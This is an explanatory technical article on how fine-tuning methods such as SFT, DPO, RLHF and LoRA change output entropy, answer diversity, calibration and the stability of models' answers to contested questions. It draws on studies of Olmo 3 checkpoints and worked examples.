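# How narrow fine-tuning changes output entropy and the stability of value-laden answers

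## What fine-tuning changes and how it is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a chosen set of examples, after a much longer first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has had only that first stage, into an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Narrow fine-tuning uses data that covers a single task, domain or viewpoint, for example to teach a model to summarise contracts or to argue from one political position. Besides teaching the skill or opinion in the data, it can change how much a model's answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly, how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and how steadily it answers value-laden questions, which call for moral, political or safety judgment and not only facts.

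### From scores to a sampled answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets when sampling. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer ends. A temperature above 1 lowers the high probabilities and raises the low ones, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* that at temperature zero the software in practice always takes the most probable token. Neither sampling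 nor changing the temperature alters the model's weights.

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and $\ln k$ when $k$ outcomes are equally likely, so a fair coin has 0.69 nats and an even three-way split has 1.10. *LP-SFT* (2026), a paper on a gentler form of fine-tuning, cites evidence that real next-token entropies cluster near $\ln 1$, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$, as they would if one token had all the probability or two or three tokens were equally likely.

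Suppose a model must answer a political question with "support", "oppose" or "neutral", and the probabilities of these answers at temperature 1 are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Their contributions to the entropy are 0.095, 0.202 and 0.078, for a total of about 0.375 nats. Most of the entropy comes from the two unlikely answers.

To see the effect of temperature there is no need to recover the scores. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write the same operation as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

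| Temperature | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.965 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With the same weights and prompt, the model gives an answer other than "support" about once in 29 samples at temperature 0.7 and more than once in five at 1.5. How far temperature can move an answer depends on its margin, the log-odds of that answer over its rival. A figure for how much a model's answers vary means very little unless the temperature is also reported.

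Real answers are many tokens long, and temperature affects how each one is sampled, so the stance of a whole paragraph may not follow this arithmetic. Some of the added variation at 1.5 may also be noise rather than a different opinion. At most points in a sentence, most tokens would break the grammar or the sense, but softmax still gives each of them some probability, and a higher temperature gives them more. Verine and colleagues found that raising the temperature increases entropy but often fails to widen coverage of the good answers.

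### What each kind of training optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it makes the answer as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss $-\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for each token given everything before it. The dataset can be relatively small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 training prompts for the SFT stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruct model.

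LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. They train only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original, and subtracting $BA$ restores the original at any time. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Hu and colleagues maximised the same log-likelihood as in full fine-tuning, but LoRA can equally be used with a preference objective. A claim that LoRA made a model overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training loss.

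Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises a score that stands in for human approval. Ouyang and colleagues began with SFT, then had contractors rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from those rankings to give the better output of each pair the higher score $r$. Finally a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the language model to raise

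$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's distribution moves away from that of a reference model (here the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets how strongly this shift is penalized. The penalty helps keep outputs varied, and a weak one leaves the model freer to concentrate on a few high-reward answers.

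Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the best solution to the RLHF problem multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. They solved that equation for $r$ and found that the awkward rescaling factor cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What is left is a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

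$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is $\beta$ times the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Because DPO optimises only this relative preference, its loss can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

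### Why one target answer pushes probability toward one

The cross-entropy loss on a token is $-\ln p$, which reaches zero only at $p = 1$. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as training toward a target distribution $Q$ that puts probability 1 on the example's token and 0 on everything else. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is $p_k - Q_k$. With the earlier stance probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and "support" as the example answer, the gradients are −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises the score for "support" and lowers the other two, even though "support" was already the clear favourite. The gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches 1 but is nonzero for any $p$ below 1.

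Fine-tuning lowers the probability of valid alternatives along with bad ones. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) illustrates this with the German "Ich fange an", which can mean "I will begin" or "I will start". If the reference translation uses "start", a model that puts nearly all its probability on "begin" incurs a very large loss, even though "begin" is also correct.

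Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that an image classifier that gets nearly all its training examples right can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss worsened, meaning that the network's top answers improved even as its probabilities became less accurate. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar in language models. Their SFT models began to overfit on validation loss after one pass through the data, but the team trained them for sixteen passes because human ratings kept improving.

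Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match the distribution of answers in its data, so it does not always narrow the model's outputs. If a dataset holds 100 answers to one prompt, 70 in support and 30 opposed, the loss is lowest when the model assigns those positions probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The loss pushes the model toward certainty when a prompt has a single target or many that agree, as is usually the case in narrow datasets. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several model families that the range of outputs shrinks after SFT. They attribute this to training that neglects rare patterns in the new data and erodes what the model knew before. *TMS* (2026) reports that SFT on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, raised first-attempt success while sharply reducing the spread of final answers.

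The best evidence that fine-tuning can either raise or lower output entropy comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune four small instruct models on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options. They used the model's probabilities for those options to compute the chance that two independent draws would agree, then divided it by the chance that two human respondents from the group would agree. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the group's, and a ratio above 1 means they vary too little.

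Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning moved it further away, to a ratio of 2.22 on the General Social Survey, before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. On a separate programming task, two of the models initially wrote more varied programs than human coders do, and fine-tuning reduced that variety.

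These datasets sampled a varied population, unlike a dataset built to be one-sided. A model that gives more uniform answers after training on one viewpoint may simply have learned its data well.

### Five measures that are easy to confuse

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the next token. *LProp* (2026) follows a common convention and averages it over all positions in an answer. This measure mixes uncertainty over wording with uncertainty over substance. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, point out that a model entirely certain of a fact can look highly uncertain only because it has many ways to phrase it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generally lowers token-level uncertainty, by amounts that depend heavily on the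 task, but this does not directly show how fine-tuning affects opinions.

Answer entropy uses the same formula but counts answers with the same meaning as one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers, group those that imply each other, add up the probability in each group and take the entropy over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings and 0.33 nats over the two meanings.

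The result depends on how accurately the answers are grouped. Hoche and colleagues tested a standard classifier for this task on pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, and it gave them an average similarity of just 0.29. Fine-tuning often changes the length of answers, so careless grouping could count a change in style as a change in the content of the answer.

Responses to value-laden questions can naturally be grouped by stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sample five responses to each question at temperature 0.7 and use GPT-4o to assign each response probabilities of supporting, opposing or staying neutral on the topic. The average of these probabilities is the stance distribution. They also average over the 50 questions in a topic, so an even split on immigration could come from a model whose stance varies between responses to the same question,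 or from one that consistently supports immigration on half the questions and opposes it on the other half.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

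$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model that answers 100 questions with confidence 0.99 and gets 80 right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19. Calculating ECE requires an answer key, which most moral and political questions lack. Researchers can substitute a human population for the key, as Skobelev and colleagues did, but this measures resemblance to people rather than correctness.

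Sampling stability is how often repeated samples of the same prompt give the same decision. One measure of it is the chance that two samples agree, which is the sum of the squared decision probabilities. For the earlier stance example, this is 0.93 at temperature 0.7, 0.82 at 1.0 and 0.64 at 1.5. Stability usually falls as answer entropy rises, but a model can have high answer entropy and still be stable if its different answers lead to the same decision, as when it refuses a request on five different grounds.

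Paraphrase consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when a question's wording or the order of its options changes but its meaning does not. Resampling a single prompt cannot measure this. At temperature zero, a model normally returns the same answer to a given prompt every time, so its sampling stability is perfect, but a small edit to the prompt may still reverse the answer. Peeperkorn and colleagues used a single prompt throughout their experiment partly because small differences in wording can lead to vastly different outputs.

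Output entropy and the stability of a model's answers can diverge widely. Suppose three models each answer the question "Should a hospital tell an employer about a worker's diagnosis if the employer asks?" 100 times, and then answer a reworded version another 100 times. Model A always opposes disclosure, in a differently worded paragraph each time. Model B answers "No" every time to the first version and "Yes" every time to the second. Model C answers "No" 70 times and "Unsure" 30 times to both versions.

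| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | high | near 0 | about 0.61 nats |
| Answer entropy, per wording | 0 | 0 | about 0.61 nats |
| Chance that two samples agree | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Same leading answer after rewording | yes | no | yes |
| Calibration | no answer key | no answer key | no answer key |

A has the most settled stance of the three and B the least, but ranking them by token entropy alone would reverse that order.

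Model C is harder to judge. Suppose it replied "Unsure" every time before it was fine-tuned on a few hundred answers opposing disclosure. Its answer entropy has risen from zero to 0.61 nats, yet it now opposes disclosure in 70 of 100 samples. The other 30 could mean that it barely learned the value, but they could also reflect mixed training data, a high sampling temperature or a large shift that stopped partway. "Weakly learned" has to mean more than that the samples vary, for instance that a rewording, a user's objection or a later round of training easily changes the answer. If a value-laden answer varies more between samples after fine-tuning, was the value weakly learned in that sense?

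## Where Olmo 3 loses variety during its training

To interpret variation in a model's answers, one first has to know how much variety ordinary training leaves and which stage removes the rest. Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders cannot compare the stages. For Olmo 3, a family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI published the weights after each stage, together with the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with about seven billion parameters.

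### Three routes from one base model

The 13 models are a base model and 12 descendants in three lineages. The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The Instruct models went through the same three stages but answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models were trained by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

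Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks, from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions, usually with 500 prompts each. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The top-p setting limited each sampling step to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The team removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

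They scored each set of 16 answers in four ways:

- Lexical diversity counts the distinct word sequences, relative to the number one would expect in that much text.
- Semantic diversity, the main measure, uses a separate network that turns each answer into a vector. The score is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, so 0 means that all the answers land in the same place and values near 1 mean that they have little in common.
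- The Vendi score uses the same vectors to estimate how many effectively different answers the 16 contain. It therefore cannot count as independent confirmation of the semantic score.
- Logical diversity comes from a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It is 0 when the answers imply each other, 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs implication.

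None of these measures is token entropy or answer entropy. Semantic diversity is the closest to answer entropy, but it does not group answers by stance. Two essays that oppose the death penalty for different reasons could score as less similar than two similarly structured essays that reach opposite conclusions.

The stage-by-stage changes, as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks, were:

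| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The sampling temperature does not explain losses of this size. Moving the base model from its recommended temperature of 1.0 to the study's settings reduced its semantic diversity by only 11%.

On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories became less varied in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80). A judge model preferred them to the base model's stories in 97% of comparisons, which suggests that they also got better.

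Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. About 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions and 57–64% in mathematics, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. RL-Zero's 93% looks less impressive because those models solved 50–61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Contested questions have no answer key, so this method can't separate error from legitimate variety there.

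### Data or method

Earlier studies attributed the loss to particular training methods, some to SFT and others to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it more to the data, because Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages. They argue that two related teachers write similar answers and SFT reproduces that narrow mixture, leaving little variety for DPO to remove, whereas broader SFT data leaves more variety, which DPO then reduces.

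This comparison does not isolate the effect of data breadth. Instruct-SFT was initialised from Think-SFT, not the base model. Think-SFT had already lost 62%, so the 38% in the table is the loss that remained after a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may also reflect the dynamics of retraining a collapsed model. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of sources, since one consists of reasoning traces and the other omits them and adds function calls. The lineages finished at almost the same level, 38% and 34%, so breadth of data may affect when variety is lost but not how much is lost in the end. A direct test would train copies of one base model on matched datasets from two, five and twenty teachers, but the team leaves such interventions to future work.

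A second round of SFT on a model that had already lost variety raised semantic diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. This result matters for narrow fine-tuning. Answers can vary more after fine-tuning because the new data is more varied than the old.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They suppressed the reasoning in the Think models and report that diversity did not recover. In their results, this holds for most tasks but not for summarisation. Semantic diversity in summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summary in 12.5% of comparisons instead of 38%, so the added variety was hardly useful.

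Other model families lose variety at other points. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average token entropy. It can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at each step. On story writing, SFT cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO made the larger cut, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

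*The Alignment Tax* (2026) followed Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, through the same stages. Ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.28 clusters in the base model, 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. The paper identifies DPO as the main cause because the share of questions with all ten answers in one cluster rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, but the average number of clusters fell about equally during SFT and DPO. The clusters are based on shared words, so they may miss the kind of loss that Olmo 3 shows. The three studies use different measures, training recipes and model sizes, and no single stage is responsible for the loss in all of them.

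### Sixteen answers to a contested question

Two of the 15 tasks were meant to show whether training imposes one perspective. PRISM draws on human feedback about subjective and multicultural questions, and WildBench consists of hard requests from real users. On PRISM, the Think model's semantic diversity fell 78%, from 0.408 to 0.091. Its Vendi score, the effective number of different answers, fell from 4.6 to 1.6, while lexical diversity tripled. The Instruct model's semantic diversity ended at 0.090, so its broader data had no lasting benefit on PRISM. Even right after SFT, Instruct had regained only 13% of the diversity Think-SFT lost on PRISM, compared with a median of 40% across all tasks.

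Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost the most variety on value-pluralism tasks, but the per-task numbers are more mixed. Think lost slightly more on XSum, a news summarisation task, than on PRISM, and it lost only 48% on WildBench. PRISM is better evidence about values than WildBench, but it is one dataset.

Logical diversity complicates the PRISM result. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The score is 1 plus the average probability of contradiction minus the average probability of implication, so contradiction was about 4 percentage points more likely than implication in Think's samples and about 5 points less likely in Instruct's. Think's answers had become more alike but still, on balance, contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot determine whether this is a genuine plurality of stances or internal incoherence.

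Suppose the question is whether rich countries should admit more refugees. A model with plural stances might give nine answers in favour and seven against, each coherent. An incoherent model might give 16 answers in favour but include the claim that refugees lower wages in some and the claim that they raise wages in others. Both sets would contain contradictions, and a single average would not distinguish them.

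The 1.04 may also partly reflect how sentences were matched. The classifier handles single sentences, so the team paired them by position, comparing the third sentence of one answer with the third of another. PRISM answers averaged more than 700 words across the models. Two balanced essays with the same conclusion could register as contradictory if one opened with the arguments for and the other with the arguments against. Sorting the samples by stance, as Bhatia and colleagues do, would show whether the model takes both sides, and rewording the questions would test whether either stance is stable.

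Karouzos and colleagues note that a model's answers may vary widely and still omit a viewpoint, or look nearly uniform and keep the stances that matter. The 78% figure is a solid measurement of how far the answers converged, but it does not show whether any opinions went missing, or which ones.

### How preference training turns a slight lean into near-certainty

The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect concentration even when people are almost evenly divided. For a single prompt, with $R(y)$ as the reward for answer $y$, the RLHF objective from the previous section is to maximise

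$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution on which DPO is built. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

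$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\ln \pi(y)$ gives $\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating yields the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For two answers $a$ and $b$ the constant cancels, and what remains is a statement about the margin:

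$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Training adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Because $\beta$ is small, a small gap becomes a large addition. Take a reference model that splits 55/45 between two answers, and a reward that favours the first by 0.1:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Added to the margin | Probability of the favoured answer | Answer entropy (nats) |
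|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 55% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.996% | 0.0004 |

At a weight of 0.05, the multiplier is $\exp(2)$, or about 7.4, which raises the odds from 1.22 to about 9. At 0.01, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the second answer appears about once in 27,000 samples.

The usual reward model fits the gap between two answers' rewards so that $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$ matches the share of raters who prefer $a$. Since $\sigma(0.1)$ is 0.525, a gap of 0.1 means that raters split 52.5 to 47.5, which is enough to produce every row of the table. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a more lopsided case, in which 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. A weight of 0.1 then raises the 4-to-1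 odds to the tenth power, and the optimal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They report that commonly used weights are between 0.01 and 0.1.

They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which both holds the model near the reference and sets how sharply it favours the better-rewarded answer. Their remedy gives each effect its own weight. They grant that sharpening can be useful when raters disagree through carelessness, since it then works like a majority vote. But on a moral question, the minority may simply hold another view, and sharpening suppresses that view. The arithmetic also predicts overconfidence on factual questions after DPO, which the next section covers.

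Raising the sampling temperature is a poor way to undo this. For a one-token answer, temperature divides the margin, so bringing the last row back to 90/10 would take a temperature of about 4.6. Slocum and colleagues' DPO model already produced strings of non-words at a temperature of 1.4.

The formula is not a reliable forecast, because it describes the optimum and real training may stop far short of that. Olmo 3's RL stage had no KL penalty. According to the formula, that would put all the probability on the best-rewarded answers, but the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their semantic diversity. DPO lowered Think's diversity by only 4 points, and it slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and programming tasks.

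The formula can also err in the other direction. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ideal solution leaves their relative odds unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often cannot represent that ideal distribution, and that a small KL weight then pushes it toward one valid answer, because a single fixed sequence is easy to learn. The paper's prediction is only qualitative. So the formula gives the direction of the pressure and its dependence on $\beta$, but how far a model moves has to be measured.

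### Steady answers without a reason behind them

When a model has few plausible next tokens, the way one samples from it makes less difference. Yang and colleagues found that instruct models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models, and at the start of an answer the drop could be from 12 to 1.2. They then scored models on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, under cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) and loose sampling (temperature 1.0 with no cut-off):

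| Model | Cautious | Loose | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

At 70 billion parameters, the two models score the same under cautious sampling but differ by 12 points under loose sampling. The smaller instruct model still lost a fifth of its score, so calling it "insensitive to decoding" is an overstatement. These scores are also averages over many questions. A model could change its answers to individual questions and keep the same average, so a steady score is not direct evidence of sampling stability.

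A model's branching factor also depends on the prompt, not just the weights. Yang and colleagues found that it was higher when they gave models feedback that invalidated part of a plan than when the feedback was that everything was on track. The difference was smaller in the more heavily trained models, but a measurement on a single prompt where nothing has gone wrong would still miss it.

Choosing a random number is a cleaner test, because there is no reason to prefer any answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random integer between 1 and $N$ and computed the probability of every integer directly from the model's token probabilities, without drawing samples. Adding up two spellings of each number makes this a measure of answer entropy. For $N = 30$ a perfectly even choice has an entropy of 3.40 nats. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy in all 15 pairs of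 base and instruct models that gave usable answers:

| Model line | Base (nats) | Instruct (nats) | Instruct model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 3.34 | 3.19 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.37 | 2.60 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.26 | 0.11 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.35 | 0.003 | 17 |

The base models' prompts contained two worked examples, while the instruct models' were chat prompts with "Answer: " already filled in, but both forced a number to come next. The sampling software did not cause the loss of variety, since a top-p of 0.95 shifted a median of only 3.5% of the probability, far less than instruction tuning did in any pair.

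Gemma's instruct model puts more than 99.9% of its probability on 17. Its entropy is as low as any firmly held moral stance could produce, though nobody would say that it holds a deep conviction about 17. Qwen3-1.7B chose 15 with probability 0.993 when "Answer: " was filled in, but without those characters its most likely answer was 12, with probability 0.807. A researcher who sampled only one version of the prompt would see a fairly settled preference, which a trivial change of format replaces with another.

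Temperature zero can also hide a near-tie. Ansari ran some of the models on two machines with different number formats. The top choice differed between the machines in 8 of 125 cases, where a rounding difference was enough to change it.

The number experiment is also relevant to a dispute about where the concentration comes from. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found strong convergence in Olmo 3 and Tulu 3.1 as early as SFT. It argues that this convergence was latent in the base models, which converge on similar answers under suitable prompts. Yang and colleagues found supporting evidence by letting a base model write and having a small instruct model supply a single word whenever the base model's next-word prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and they were enough to lower the branching factor.

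That explanation is incomplete, because in Ansari's data the base model's preferences often do not predict the instruct model's. Gemma's base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share, but tuning made it nearly certain. Qwen3-1.7B's base model favoured 17, but tuning nearly eliminated it in favour of 15. Perhaps tuning brings out styles of answer that the base model already has, but the particular answer it settles on can be new. If so, a base model's leanings would be an unreliable guide to the finished model's stance on value-laden questions.

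### From millions of examples to a few hundred

Narrow fine-tuning differs from this kind of training in scale and starting point, so the percentages for Olmo 3 should not carry over. Olmo 3's developers used more than two million SFT examples across many tasks, while a narrow dataset may hold a few hundred. Narrow fine-tuning also usually starts from an instruct model that has already lost most of its variety. On PRISM-like questions, 16 answers from such a model may include fewer than two effectively different ones. One-sided data, such as one culture's answers to contested questions, can still change which answer the model gives, but there is little variety left to remove. More varied data can restore some, as it did in Instruct-SFT and when Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on survey answers.

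The pull toward the training data's spread carries over to the model's outputs. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the chance of two draws agreeing differs between the model and the source of its data by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. The guarantee applies only to prompts on which the model has learned the distribution well.

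With little data, chance also affects how varied a model's answers are. Suppose opinion on a question splits 50/50, and two fine-tuning runs on small samples end at 60/40 and 40/60. The runs average 50/50, but within each run two draws agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. Skobelev and colleagues show that, in general, when fitted models match the target on average, variation between runs can only make them more concentrated than the target. If the runs share a bias because there was too little data to move the model far from where it started, they can be either more or less concentrated than the target. It is therefore hard to tell from a single fine-tuned model whether its spread comes from the data or from chance in sampling. The obvious check is to repeat the run with a different sample.

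More data from the same population shrinks both errors in SFT, but it doesn't prevent sharpening in preference fine-tuning, because the sharpened distribution is the optimum of the objective. If raters split 52.5 to 47.5, collecting ten times as many comparisons will give a more precise estimate of the reward gap, but at a KL weight of 0.01 the optimal model will still almost never give the minority's answer.

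## Confidence after preference training and after LoRA

Preference training sharpens the model's output distribution, which removes the minority's answer on contested questions and causes overconfidence on questions with a correct answer. The overconfident model puts nearly all its probability on one option, but its accuracy does not rise to match. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch as the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

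### Overconfidence after DPO and RLHF

In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said that the base model's confidence tracked its accuracy well and that RLHF made this calibration worse. Later developers mostly stopped publishing such results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The evidence therefore comes from open models, which are much smaller.

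*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. According to the paper, this is because base training and SFT use a proper loss, which a model can minimise only by matching the true frequencies. DPO's loss depends only on how far training shifts the odds between two answers, so minimising it doesn't require the model to match those frequencies.

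Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a more specific explanation, which they call preference collapse. They use this term for the tendency of a model trained on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one more heavily than people do, as the KL-regularised optimum predicts. They argue that this also happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The step from long chat answers to single letters is harder to establish. Their calibration plots show the predicted overconfidence, but no experiment varies the collapse while holding everything else fixed.

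They also call the problem universal, which goes too far. They picked their four models because each was badly calibrated, and they passed over Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. Preference training can evidently leave a model overconfident, but a model can go through a developer's full training and still be decently calibrated.

### The repair is mostly ordinary fine-tuning

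Xiao and colleagues tested three models trained with DPO and one, Vicuna-7B, that they class as an RLHF model. They told each model to reply with a single letter and defined its confidence as that letter's share of the probability on A, B, C and D. Their main repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), works as follows:

1. Take the finished, preference-trained model. Nobody needs the earlier checkpoints.
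2. Collect 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, drawn from three datasets of general, medical and science questions.
3. Train the model for five passes to give the correct letter, with the loss $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

Xiao and colleagues also designed a term that penalises miscalibration, but it made little difference in this setting, so they reported the runs trained without it. The reported CFT is therefore plain SFT on answer letters.

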